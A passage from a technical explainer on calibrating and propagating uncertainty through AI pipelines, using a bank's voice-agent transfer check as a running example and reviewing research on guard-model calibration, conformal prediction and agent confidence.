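| The caller's agreement | Recogniser and the component that decides whose turn it is to speak | "Ok" spoken over the agent became a registered deal in 5 of 30 cascade calls (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | The bank sends money on terms the caller never accepted |
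| Nobody is coaching the caller | No component in a cascade | 35 of 36 second voices missing from transcripts (Mangla) | The check can't respond to a known sign of fraud |

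## Calibrating confidence for each stage and for the whole pipeline

The 13% error rate on amounts is an average across the bank's calls. To treat a doubtful call differently from a clear one, the check needs a calibrated confidence for each amount. The bank can test the recogniser's calibration on the calls it has already labelled.

### Testing one component

The bank sorts the amounts into bins by the recogniser's confidence. In each bin, it compares the average confidence with the share of amounts that were right. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. If the recogniser is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, and if it is overconfident, they fall below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

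ECE = sum over all bins of (cases in the bin ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|.

These are invented results for 1,000 amounts, 130 of them wrong:

| Confidence | Amounts | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 150 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 90–100% | 800 | 98% | 92.5% | 5.5 | 4.4 |

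The ECE is 6.4 percentage points, or 0.064. The top bin has the smallest gap, but it contains 60 of the 130 wrong amounts. If the bank asked callers to repeat every amount with a confidence below 90%, those 60 would still reach the check.

A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a component can be perfectly calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence. A recogniser that attached 87% to every amount would have an ECE of zero here, but the bank couldn't use it to tell a doubtful call from a clear one. The Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², penalises this. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The recogniser in the table scores about 0.104, which is better than the constant recogniser's 0.113, even though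 its ECE is worse.

The ECE also depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, sometimes enough to change which of two methods looks better. Because it adds up absolute gaps, it doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

### Repairing confidence with a temperature

A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described in 2017, divides every raw score z by the same number T before the conversion:

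probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ sum over all answers j of exp(zⱼ ÷ T).

Suppose "nine hundred" and "nineteen hundred" are the only candidates, and the first has a raw score 3 points higher. The probability of "nine hundred" is 95% without scaling and falls to 82% with T = 2. The bank chooses the T that gives the true answers the highest likelihood on labelled calls that the recogniser wasn't trained on.

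The top answer stays the same, so the recogniser makes as many mistakes as before, but a check that compares a probability with a threshold can still change its decision. If a check blocks anything with at least a 10% chance of being unsafe, a request rated at 5% passes. At T = 2 the same request is rated at 19%, and the check blocks it.

A single temperature corrects average overconfidence, but the right correction may vary from call to call. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added noise to recorded sentences and checked Whisper's confidence in each token, meaning a word or part of a word. The ECE stayed near 0.04 until the noise was about 5 decibels louder than the speech. In the heaviest noise, it reached 0.240, and 22.4% of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7.

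As a remedy, Huo and colleagues trained a small model to find tokens that were probably overconfident and lower the confidence of only those tokens. In heavy noise, this cut the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036. But they had trained the model only on heavy noise, and when the noise was just slightly louder than the speech, the ECE doubled from 0.038 to 0.076. Similarly, a bank that tunes confidence scores on its worst phone lines could make the scores less reliable on ordinary ones.

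A company that trains its own models can also calibrate them during training. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) did this for image classifiers by making the final layer learn more slowly than the rest of the network, which removed the need for a separate calibration set. A bank that buys its recogniser can't do this, and it can apply temperature scaling only if the supplier provides raw scores or probabilities.

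### The confidence of guard models

Many safety checks are themselves models, so their confidence needs testing too. A guard model, for example, is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on users' requests and 11.4% on models' responses.

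The study's most striking result is harder to interpret. On requests written to get around safety rules, a guard called WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With an F1 that high, WildGuard was wrong on at most about 13% of requests. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so if both figures are right, most of the 34.9% came from confidence that was too low.

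Temperature scaling helped only a little. It reduced WildGuard's average ECE on requests from 14.4% to 14.0% but raised the ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard on responses, from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. They also tried contextual calibration, which uses a guard's output for a blank input to estimate its bias and correct for it. On requests, this improved calibration for five of the six guards they tested but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1%.

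When the request was a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. This matters more to the bank than the average ECE because, if a speech detector discards the caller's words, a guard like this would approve the empty transcript with near certainty. The software around the guard should treat an empty transcript as missing evidence.

These guards are now old, and a follow-up had better results with temperature scaling. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six small general-purpose models and four guards on the same set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Fitting one temperature to each general-purpose model cut its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The scaling probably worked better because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the two sets were alike. The models were also different, so the comparison with 2024 isn't exact. But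 both results suggest that a bank should fit the temperature on its own calls.

Hu also shows that ECE is a poor basis for choosing a safety check. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Another of the five, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of harmless items, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones. Even a calibrated model would show some gap when items are split by their true label, but not one that large. The guards were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models, but two of them missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items.

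Some newer guards are designed to be calibrated from the start. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, so its decision depends on every word. Its average ECE was 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate the risk itself and evaluates it with both the Brier score and the ECE.

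### Why calibrated parts don't make a calibrated whole

Suppose the recogniser gets 90% of amounts right, the component that fills the amount slot does its own step correctly 90% of the time, and both are calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 81%, but this is the chance that both are right only if their errors are unrelated. Lin and colleagues give the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes:

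P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 85.5%. Depending on the correlation, it can be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

The proof that calibration doesn't carry over from the steps to the whole task uses a single coin toss. Two steps each succeed half the time, and each has a confidence of 50%, so both are calibrated. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The product of the confidences is 25% in both cases, so it is miscalibrated in both. The proof assumes that the task succeeds exactly when every step does, which isn't true of an agent that notices a failed step and tries again.

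Other simple ways of combining confidences don't solve this. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers using the lowest confidence in the run, on the principle that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. For the two components above, that gives 90%, the most optimistic answer possible. Averaging fails too. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) constructs two perfectly calibrated scores whose average is 0.25 in a quarter of cases, even though the predicted event never happens in those cases.

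A better target is the chance that the whole task will succeed given what has happened so far, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes. Agents' own estimates of this may not be good enough. Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem of combining steps, but *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that labelled runs take a lot of resources to produce, because each one requires running the agent and judging the result.

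A confidence score also has to be tested against the output it will accompany. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a system in which several models diagnose faults in recorded Wi-Fi traffic and a later stage settles their disagreements. Its confidence score drew on how much the models agreed. The score failed when tested against the models' raw verdicts, 25% of which were wrong, because the models often agreed that there was no fault when one had been confirmed. The later stage reduced the error rate to 4%, but the remaining errors were spread evenly across confidence levels, so the score could not pick out the doubtful cases.

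### When the later stage meets predicted inputs

A more basic problem is that teams often develop and calibrate each component in a chain separately, using correct inputs. In the finished system, each later component instead receives the earlier one's predictions, which may be wrong.

*Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes two consequences. First, the later component receives kinds of input it wasn't calibrated on. Second, its answer can be right for the input it received but wrong for the system, like the 900 in the bank call. Adjusting for unusual inputs addresses only the first problem.

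If the team has cases labelled from the original input to the final answer, it can calibrate the whole chain as one model. Gong and colleagues also offer a method for teams that have only separate test sets for the two components. It splits the system's error into two parts:

- U is how much the final answer changes when the later component receives the earlier one's prediction instead of the correct value.
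- W is the later component's own error when it receives the correct value.

The system's error can't exceed U + W. Suppose U is below 0.3 in 95% of cases and W is below 0.2 in 95% of cases. Each limit fails at most 5% of the time, so the total error stays below 0.5 in at least 90% of cases, however the two errors are related. The method tries different ways of dividing the 10% allowed failure rate between U and W and keeps the one that gives the smallest limit on total error.

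They tested this on indoor photographs. One model estimated the depth of each scene, and a second used two depth maps to predict how much the two views overlapped. Each prediction was an interval that should have contained the true overlap 90% of the time:

| What the team calibrated | Intervals containing the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second model, by two methods | 27.5% and 19.6% | 0.33 and 0.30 |
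| The whole chain, on end-to-end data | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| U and W, on separate data | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| U and W, within groups of similar depth maps | 90.8% | 1.22 |

The first row is strong evidence against calibrating only the last component. One of its two methods corrects for shifted inputs but still reached only 27.5%. The other rows are less encouraging than they look. An overlap ratio lies between 0 and 1, so an interval 1.14 wide rules out very little. That interval correctly reflected the uncertainty in the chain's predictions, which were too poor to be of much use.

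The 90.8% is also not guaranteed. Gong and colleagues' threshold formula requires each group to have at least 19 cases from each test set to produce a finite 90% interval, but their groups averaged 10. They report that using too many groups made the intervals contain the truth less often than intended.

### Split conformal prediction

The intervals in that experiment came from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence. The commonest version is called split conformal prediction, because it sets some labelled cases aside for calibration. For the bank, it would work like this:

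1. Label 99 transfer calls that played no part in training the recogniser.
2. Give each call a score of 1 minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the true amount. A high score means the truth looked unlikely.
3. Choose an error allowance, such as 10%.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold. If the result isn't a whole number, round it up.
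5. On a new call, keep every candidate amount whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the bank keeps every amount with a probability of at least 0.30. In the earlier example, "nine hundred" had a probability of 0.55 and "nineteen hundred" had 0.42, so the set contains both amounts, one on each side of the 1,000 limit.

The set will contain the true amount at least 90% of the time, provided only that the calls are exchangeable, meaning that the new call could have come in any position among the 99 without changing the probabilities. The new call's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true amount is in the set exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance. Ties can only raise this chance. The recogniser doesn't have to be accurate, nor do its probabilities have to be calibrated, though a bad recogniser will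 produce large sets.

The bank needs a score for every amount a caller might say. If the recogniser returns only five candidates and the true amount isn't among them, the score for that call is effectively infinite. If this happens in more than 10% of calibration calls, the threshold is infinite too, and the set has to include every possible amount.

Smaller allowances need more labelled calls. With 99 calls, the smallest possible allowance is 1%, and an allowance of 0.1% needs at least 999 calls. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. The true coverage varies from one set of 99 calls to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 points around 90%. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026), which uses the method to keep a robot clear of obstacles, uses a stricter allowance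 so that most calibration sets reach the target.

### Covering three stages at once

Suppose the check relies on three prediction sets, for the recognised words, the intent and the amount, and each set contains the truth in 90% of calls. If their misses are independent, all three contain the truth in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of calls. If we don't know how the misses are related, we can guarantee only 70%, because misses that never coincide add up to 30%.

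The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% allowance equally among the three stages, so the misses can't add up to more than 10%. With 99 calibration calls, the threshold at each stage moves from the 90th smallest score to the 97th. The higher threshold makes the sets larger, and some of the increase is unnecessary if the stages tend to fail on the same calls.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proposes using the same threshold for all three stages. The method runs the whole pipeline on each calibration call, so later stages receive predicted inputs as they will in use, and records the highest of the three stages' scores. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these recorded scores.

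All three scores are below a threshold exactly when the highest of them is. If the calls are exchangeable, so are their highest scores, and ordinary split conformal prediction applies to those scores. On a new call, all three sets then contain the truth at least 90% of the time. Without ties, that rate is at most 1 ÷ (n + 1) above the target, where n is the number of calibration cases.

Kotte tested the methods on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. Kotte used 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing.

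| Method | Threshold with 99 calibration cases | Guaranteed joint coverage | Result in Kotte's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 90th smallest score at each stage | 70% | 86.5% |
| Bonferroni | 97th smallest score at each stage | 90% | 93.4% |
| PASC | 90th smallest of the highest scores | 90% | 96.4% |

Using one threshold for all stages makes sense only if their scores are comparable. If one stage's scores are much higher than the others', that stage will largely determine the threshold, and the sets for the other stages will be larger than necessary.

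### What the 96.4% measures

The theorem is correct, but the experiment probably doesn't test it. In the theorem, each score depends on the true answer. Kotte's formulas for the experiment instead use the probability of the predicted answer: the predicted tag for each word, the top-ranked knowledge-base entry and the most probable type. In the bank call, the caller said nineteen hundred, so the correct score is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The experiment's formula would give 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, whatever the caller had said.

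With scores like these, "coverage" is the share of sentences on which the models were confident enough to pass the threshold. A pipeline that got every name wrong with 99% confidence would have high coverage. The code may differ from the printed formulas, but other details support this reading. The news data sorts names into only four kinds, so it has no correct answers for a stage with 18 types. According to an appendix, the guarantee also concerns whether the output falls inside a chosen "acceptance event", and the method can't make a wrong pipeline right.

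This changes the meaning of the results on unfamiliar text. With thresholds from news text, PASC and Bonferroni both had 100% coverage on Twitter posts and Wikipedia articles, which Kotte presents as robustness. If coverage means acceptance, both methods accepted every output on these texts, and a safety check that did this would provide no protection.

PASC's coverage also doesn't fit the theorem well. With 1,000 calibration cases and no tied scores, coverage at a 90% target should average at most about 90.1%, but PASC reached 96.4%. Its coverage was exactly the same at a 95% target, probably because many sentences had almost identical scores, so both targets led to the same threshold.

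Ties can't explain the result at an 80% target, where PASC covered only 76.6%. The theorem guarantees at least 80% on average for any allowance, so Kotte's efficiency explanation, that the single threshold is less suitable for large allowances, isn't enough. A single test of this size could fall 3.4 points short by chance, but 76.6% is the average of five tests, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the calibration and test sentences probably weren't exchangeable.

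One of the paper's own checks also supports this. At a 90% target, the name-finding stage alone covered 86.0% of the test sentences. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and divided them again at random, coverage averaged 90.2%. The name-finding stage's low coverage also explains the whole shortfall of the separate thresholds, whose joint coverage was 86.5%. That joint figure isn't evidence of errors building up across stages, because name-finding, the first stage, had already missed its target and the other two stages reduced coverage by almost nothing.

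The joint threshold is still worth trying with scores based on true answers. The bank should first identify which outputs must all be correct. If its check uses only the final amount, the bank can calibrate that amount on end-to-end data and ignore the sets for earlier stages. If the check uses the amount, the payee and the caller's agreement, the bank can apply the joint method to those three facts.

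### What a coverage guarantee leaves out

A 90% guarantee is an average over calls, so the chance that the set is right can be higher or lower for a particular call. Coverage might be nearly certain on a clear line and poor on a bad one. In Kotte's test, PASC covered every sentence in the four-fifths where the name finder was most confident, and 82% of those in the least confident fifth. Separate thresholds covered only 30% of that fifth.

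Like an average error rate, average coverage can hide a group of callers with much lower coverage. The bank can calibrate each group separately if it has enough labelled calls from each.

Forbidden requests are the most important group for a safety check. Of the bank's 1,000 transfer calls a day, 20 are forbidden. A 90% guarantee allows 100 misses, which could include all 20 forbidden requests. To prevent this, the bank can calibrate a separate threshold on calls in which the caller actually asked for more than the limit, and apply it to every candidate amount above the limit. The guarantee then holds for requests above the limit as a group, but not for each one.

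None of these guarantees holds if the calls change. If callers move from headsets to speakerphones, the old scores no longer show how new scores will rank, and the true coverage could be anything. Updating the recogniser has the same effect, so the bank has to recalibrate after each update. Lin and colleagues add that exchangeability also fails within an agent's run, because each step depends on the steps before it. Fifty steps from one run therefore can't replace fifty separate calibration cases.

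## Passing uncertainty to the check instead of a single answer

A prediction set lists the plausible amounts but doesn't give the probability of each. If the set contains both 900 and 1,900, the check can't determine whether the two are nearly tied or one has only a 4% probability, unless the component that produced the probabilities passes them on too.

Most components don't pass their uncertainty to the safety check. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a component outputs an uncertain decision as a well-formed tool call or a completed field, and the next component treats the tidy format as a sign of reliability. When the downstream component also received a signal of the upstream uncertainty, it became less overconfident in every model tested, although some agents ignore such warnings.

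### What a component can hand over

The options range from a bare answer to a probability for every possible situation:

| What the component passes on | Example from the bank call | Cost | What the check loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 900 | None | Any sign of doubt |
| An answer with a score | 900, at 96% | One extra number, which needs calibrating | What the other 4% might be |
| A ranked list | 900 at 0.96, 1,900 at 0.04 | A check that can handle several inputs | Readings that didn't make the list |
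| A word lattice | A graph of all the transcripts the recogniser considered | A recogniser that produces one, and software to search it | Doubt about anything except the words |
| A full belief | A probability for each combination of amount, payee and intent | A model of how errors arise, and many combinations | Possibilities that the designer left out |
| A written description | "Noisy line, may have said nineteen hundred" | A longer input, and another model to interpret it | Numbers that a rule can add up |

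A confidence score is the easiest improvement to make, but it doesn't show whether the other possible amounts are above the limit. Shi and colleagues add that a single number doesn't show why an answer is doubtful, so the next component can't choose a suitable remedy. A written description can give the reason, but its effect depends on the wording.

A ranked list of alternative transcripts can fill up with unimportant variations. Suppose five minor words in the call each have two equally likely versions, such as "the" and "a", which gives 32 combinations. Each of the 32 transcripts with "nine hundred" has a probability of 0.96 ÷ 32, or 3%, while each one with "nineteen hundred" has about 0.1%. A list of the ten most probable transcripts would therefore contain ten versions with "nine hundred" and omit the larger amount.

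A word lattice avoids this problem. It is a graph in which each arrow carries a word and a probability, and each path from start to finish is one transcript. Twelve arrows for the uncertain words can store all 64 transcripts, and a standard algorithm can add the probabilities of all paths through "nineteen" without listing them. But many current recognisers produce text one piece at a time and don't build a lattice. With such a recogniser, the bank could request a longer list of transcripts, merge those that give the same amount, and pass on a list of amounts.

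A full belief can also include uncertainty about the payee or the caller's intent. The number of combinations grows quickly. Five amounts, four payees and three intents make 60, but the bank needs to keep only the distinctions its rule uses.

### Adding up the readings that break the rule

A check that receives alternatives can apply its rule to each one and add up the probabilities of those that fail:

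P(violation) = sum of P(reading) over all readings that break the rule.

If the recogniser gives "nine hundred" a probability of 0.96 and "nineteen hundred" 0.04, there is a 4% chance that the caller needs verification. A check that received only 900 would treat that chance as zero. The 4% is reliable only if the recogniser's probabilities are calibrated.

Summing the probabilities can also give a different result from checking only the most likely transcript. Suppose the candidates are "send nine hundred to my sister" at 0.45, "send nineteen hundred to my sister" at 0.30 and "send nineteen hundred to my sisters" at 0.25. The amount in the most likely transcript is under the limit, but there is a 55% chance that the requested amount is over it.

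The listed candidates may not include everything the caller could have said. If "nine hundred" has a probability of 0.86, "nineteen hundred" has 0.04 and unlisted readings share the remaining 0.10, the chance of a violation is between 4% and 14%. Rescaling the two listed probabilities to add up to 1 would give 4.4%, but this assumes that the unlisted readings are as likely to be violations as the listed ones.

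The same method works across two stages, provided that the second stage processes every transcript and not only the best one. Suppose the bank verifies payments to other people but not transfers between a caller's own accounts. The recogniser gives "move it to my savings" 0.8 and "move it to my son's savings" 0.2. The intent classifier puts the chance of a payment to someone else at 5% for the first transcript and 98% for the second. The overall chance is

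0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.236,

or about 24%. If the classifier had received only the top transcript, it would have reported 5%. The extra cost is one run of the classifier per transcript, which is small for a simple classifier but can be significant for a large language model on a live call.

### When errors overlap

The average error rates of two stages don't determine how often the whole chain is wrong. If transcription and intent are each wrong in 5% of calls, at least one of them is wrong in 5% to 10% of calls, depending on how often both are wrong in the same call. For any number of stages, the chance that at least one is wrong lies between the largest single error rate and the sum of all the error rates.

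Multiplying the two 95% confidences gives a single figure, a 9.75% chance of at least one error, and omits the possible range of 5% to 10%. This calculation assumes the errors are unrelated, which is cautious here because 9.75% is near the top of the range. The same assumption is dangerous when one component is meant to catch the other's mistakes, because what matters then is how often both are wrong. That could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, but multiplying 5% by 5% gives only 0.25%.

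Instead of relying on the assumption, the bank can measure how often the intent is wrong when the transcript is right. If the intent is wrong in 1% of correctly transcribed calls, at least one stage is wrong in 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or 5.95%, of all calls. The intent classifier's other errors all occur in calls that the recogniser had already transcribed wrongly.

Lin and colleagues measured this overlap in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining plan of a built-in expert. For an agent using the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors, but 62% had none. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. More runs than predicted were free of errors because the errors clustered in the same runs.

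Multiplying an agent's stated confidences is a different calculation, and it can err in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues also gave a model chains of four unrelated questions. In the one condition where errors overlapped measurably, the product of the model's stated confidences was far too high. Overconfidence on the individual questions accounted for 0.468 of the difference, and the effect of the overlap was about a tenth as large. A team in this position should correct the individual confidences before addressing correlation.

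### Updating a belief over several turns

A conversation can provide more evidence about an uncertain amount. A belief is a probability for each possible true state, given everything observed so far, and Bayes' rule describes how to update it. With two possibilities, the calculation is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the new evidence if the first possibility is true ÷ its probability if the second is true).

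In the bank call, the odds of "nineteen hundred" against "nine hundred" start at 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The agent asks the caller to repeat the amount, and the recogniser outputs "nineteen hundred". Suppose that, in the bank's labelled calls, this output is 20 times as likely when the caller says "nineteen hundred" as when they say "nine hundred". The new odds are 20 to 24, so the chance that the amount is over the limit rises from 4% to 45%. A system that kept only the latest answer would have switched from 900 to 1,900.

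Running a recogniser again on the same noisy clip adds no evidence if it always gives the same output for the same recording. Once the first output is known, the second is certain, whatever the caller said, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the belief shouldn't change. Software that treats each run as fresh evidence can become almost certain of a mistake. Starting from even odds, if one reading favours "nine hundred" by 4 to 1, the chance that the caller said it is 80%. Counting that reading five times gives 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

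A different recogniser may extract more from the recording, but neither recogniser can recover the end of "nineteen" if a slammed door covered it. Asking the caller to repeat the amount provides a new recording, but the phone line and the caller's accent stay the same, so the bank should estimate the ratio from real repetitions rather than unrelated calls.

Callers also change their minds. Before each update, the system should allow for this:

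new belief in state s ∝ P(evidence | s) × sum over all earlier states r of P(s now | r before) × old belief in r.

The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the belief in 900 has reached 99.9% and the recogniser then outputs "nineteen hundred", with the same ratio of 20. If the system assumes the amount can't change, its belief in 1,900 rises only to 2%. If it allows a 5% chance that the caller has switched from 900 to 1,900, the belief rises to 52%. Without that allowance, a long, consistent conversation would make the system slow to accept a real correction.

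### Accepting any alternative that matches

*Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (Goller, Fraser and Graßl, 2026) shows how much useful information a recogniser's lower-ranked answers can contain. The researchers built a voice interface for Scratch, a tool in which children program by arranging blocks. They recorded 24 commands in English and German with two microphones and ran the recordings through two free recognition services, for a total of 192 trials.

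| What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The recogniser's top transcript contained the command | 46.4% |
| Any of its transcripts contained the command | 68.2% |
| The matching software's top candidate would have worked | 80.2% |
| Any of the matching software's candidates would have worked | 84.9% |

The software used the alternatives and also compared them with a fixed list of commands, so the rise from 46.4% to 84.9% combines the effects of both changes. It looked for an exact match, then for words that sound alike, such as "plays" for "place", and finally for similar spellings. The 80.2% is closer to what a user would experience, because the 84.9% includes trials where the right command was only a lower-ranked candidate. All the recordings came from one speaker, who was not a child.

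Goller and colleagues don't report false activations, in which the system carries out a command that nobody gave. Every trial contained a real command, so accepting more candidates could only improve the score. They did find that an earlier version that listened all the time was prone to accidental triggers, and they added a button that users press before speaking. An unwanted block in Scratch is also easy to undo.

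Many inputs to a safety check shouldn't trigger it. Of the bank's 1,000 transfer calls a day, 980 are permitted. Suppose the list of alternatives includes an amount above the limit in 12% of those 980 calls. A check that intervened whenever any alternative broke the rule would stop about 118 legitimate callers a day, and more if the list were longer. Adding up the probabilities of the alternatives that break the rule avoids much of this, because an alternative with a probability of 0.1% adds only 0.1% to the total.

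Accepting any match is even riskier when the match authorizes an action. If the agent has just asked whether to send the money, software that searches all the alternatives for anything like "yes" will sometimes find a match in a cough or the word "yesterday". The bank might reasonably let an unlikely alternative trigger verification, but it shouldn't treat one as consent.

### How uncertainty spreads through an agent's run

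Language-model agents also pass on plans, search queries and tool calls. The alternatives to a plan are harder to list than the alternatives to an amount, so researchers have looked for other ways to pass uncertainty to later steps.

Xia and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that stays within one model request, uncertainty that passes between software components, and uncertainty that reaches people or organisations. They argue that an uncertainty signal needs a record of what it is about, what decision it is for, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who will use it. For example, if the speech recogniser gives "nine hundred" a confidence of 96%, the next component might copy this into the payment request as "confidence: 0.96". A check could then treat it as confidence in the whole payment, although the recogniser never assessed the payee or the caller's consent. Xia and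 colleagues argue that a signal's meaning is often lost before there is any error in the number itself. Their survey is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, but labelling a score with its subject takes very little effort.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two files, and each file leads to a different but definite next action. Once the agent has opened a file, the next action involves no doubt. Before that, it was a coin toss, so all of its uncertainty is inherited. In general,

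total uncertainty of a step = uncertainty left once the earlier decisions are known + information that the earlier decisions give about this one.

The first term is an entropy, which measures how spread out the possible decisions are. The second is a mutual information, which is zero when the earlier decisions make no difference. Calculating it exactly would mean exploring every possible run, so UProp estimates it from samples. By default it runs the task 10 times. At each step it draws 10 possible decisions and picks one at random to continue the run. It then estimates the second term, the inherited uncertainty, from how much the sampled decisions at earlier steps differed from the ones it picked. If they were all the same, the estimate is zero.

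Duan and colleagues tested whether wrong answers received higher uncertainty than right ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five models working on a Linux computer, UProp averaged 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averaged the uncertainty of the steps. On a set of yes/no questions, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part of the uncertainty lowered the AUROC on the Linux test by 4.4 to 6.7 points, so that part does carry information. The overall gain is modest for the computation required, since a five-step task needs about 500 sampled decisions. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can't safely repeat a run that sends a message or deletes a file. It can't safely repeat a bank transfer either, unless the bank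 has a realistic simulation.

UProp outputs a measure of uncertainty but doesn't list the alternative answers, so a check can't use it to work out whether a rule has been broken. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on a weighted list of candidate answers. Each candidate includes part of the model's hidden state, the internal numbers the model uses to produce text. For open-ended questions, the list has an "other" category for answers the first agent didn't generate. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network predicts how to change each candidate's weight. One version multiplies each weight by a predicted factor, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a learned factor in place of a measured probability.

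Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two models on four sets of questions. One agent formed an answer from private evidence, and a second received the list and some new evidence. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight settings, between 0.62 and 0.85, and its final answers scored 0.3 to 12 points higher than those of the best competing method. It also processed 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. They compared different handovers with only one model, and there LProp corrected more of the first agent's errors than versions that passed on only the probabilities or a short written summary.

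In the same tests, UProp's AUROC was only 0.45 to 0.65, so in some settings it did no better than guessing. The comparison favours LProp, whose developers trained its update on labelled examples of each task, while UProp needs no such training. The models were also small, and they answered questions rather than taking actions. Even so, UProp's weak results suggest that a bank shouldn't rely on the scores originally reported for it without running its own test.

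LProp needs access to hidden states, which commercial model APIs usually don't provide, and changing the model may require retraining. The bank could still use LProp's most practical idea, an explicit list of weighted candidates with a category for everything else.

### Whether an agent's confidence is good enough to pass on

An agent's confidence scores may be too unreliable to be worth passing on. They usually come from asking the agent how sure it is, or from sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree. Lin and colleagues' experiments considerably support this concern.

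In one experiment, an agent using Qwen2.5-32B looked up answers to 300 questions and estimated its chance of success at every step. At the first step its estimates were 17 percentage points too low on average, but by the sixth they were 32 points too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly but was overconfident at every step. In the household simulation, Llama-3.1-8B tended to be more confident in the runs that failed (AUROC 0.293). The two household agents were, on average, about 85% confident in their first mistaken action.

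After the first of these errors, the agents got back to where they had been in about 60% of runs, but at most 10% of the runs with an error succeeded. Most runs with an error ran out of steps. A warning therefore has to come early to be useful, but these agents gave little warning when the error occurred.

Leaving out the confidence doesn't solve the problem, because a check that receives only an answer treats it as certain. Only 11% of Llama's estimates came from runs that succeeded, so assuming success every time would have had a Brier score of 0.89, where lower is better. Llama's own estimates scored 0.595, so they were misleading but still more accurate than assuming success. A constant estimate of 11% scored 0.098, so the bank would have done better to ignore Llama's estimates and use the agent's track record.

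Sampling an agent's answer several times cannot recover doubt that the recogniser discarded. If the recogniser passes on only "nine hundred", an agent that reads the transcript ten times will probably answer 900 every time, because each sample starts from the same wrong input. Sampling is more useful for decisions that the agent makes itself, such as which of two payees called Maria the caller means.

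The reliability of stated confidence also varies with the model and the task. On the lookup questions, Gemini's estimates were much too high but still distinguished successes from failures better than the step number did. In the household simulation, the step number was better than the agents' estimates for both models. A company can test stated confidence on its own completed runs before deciding whether to use it.

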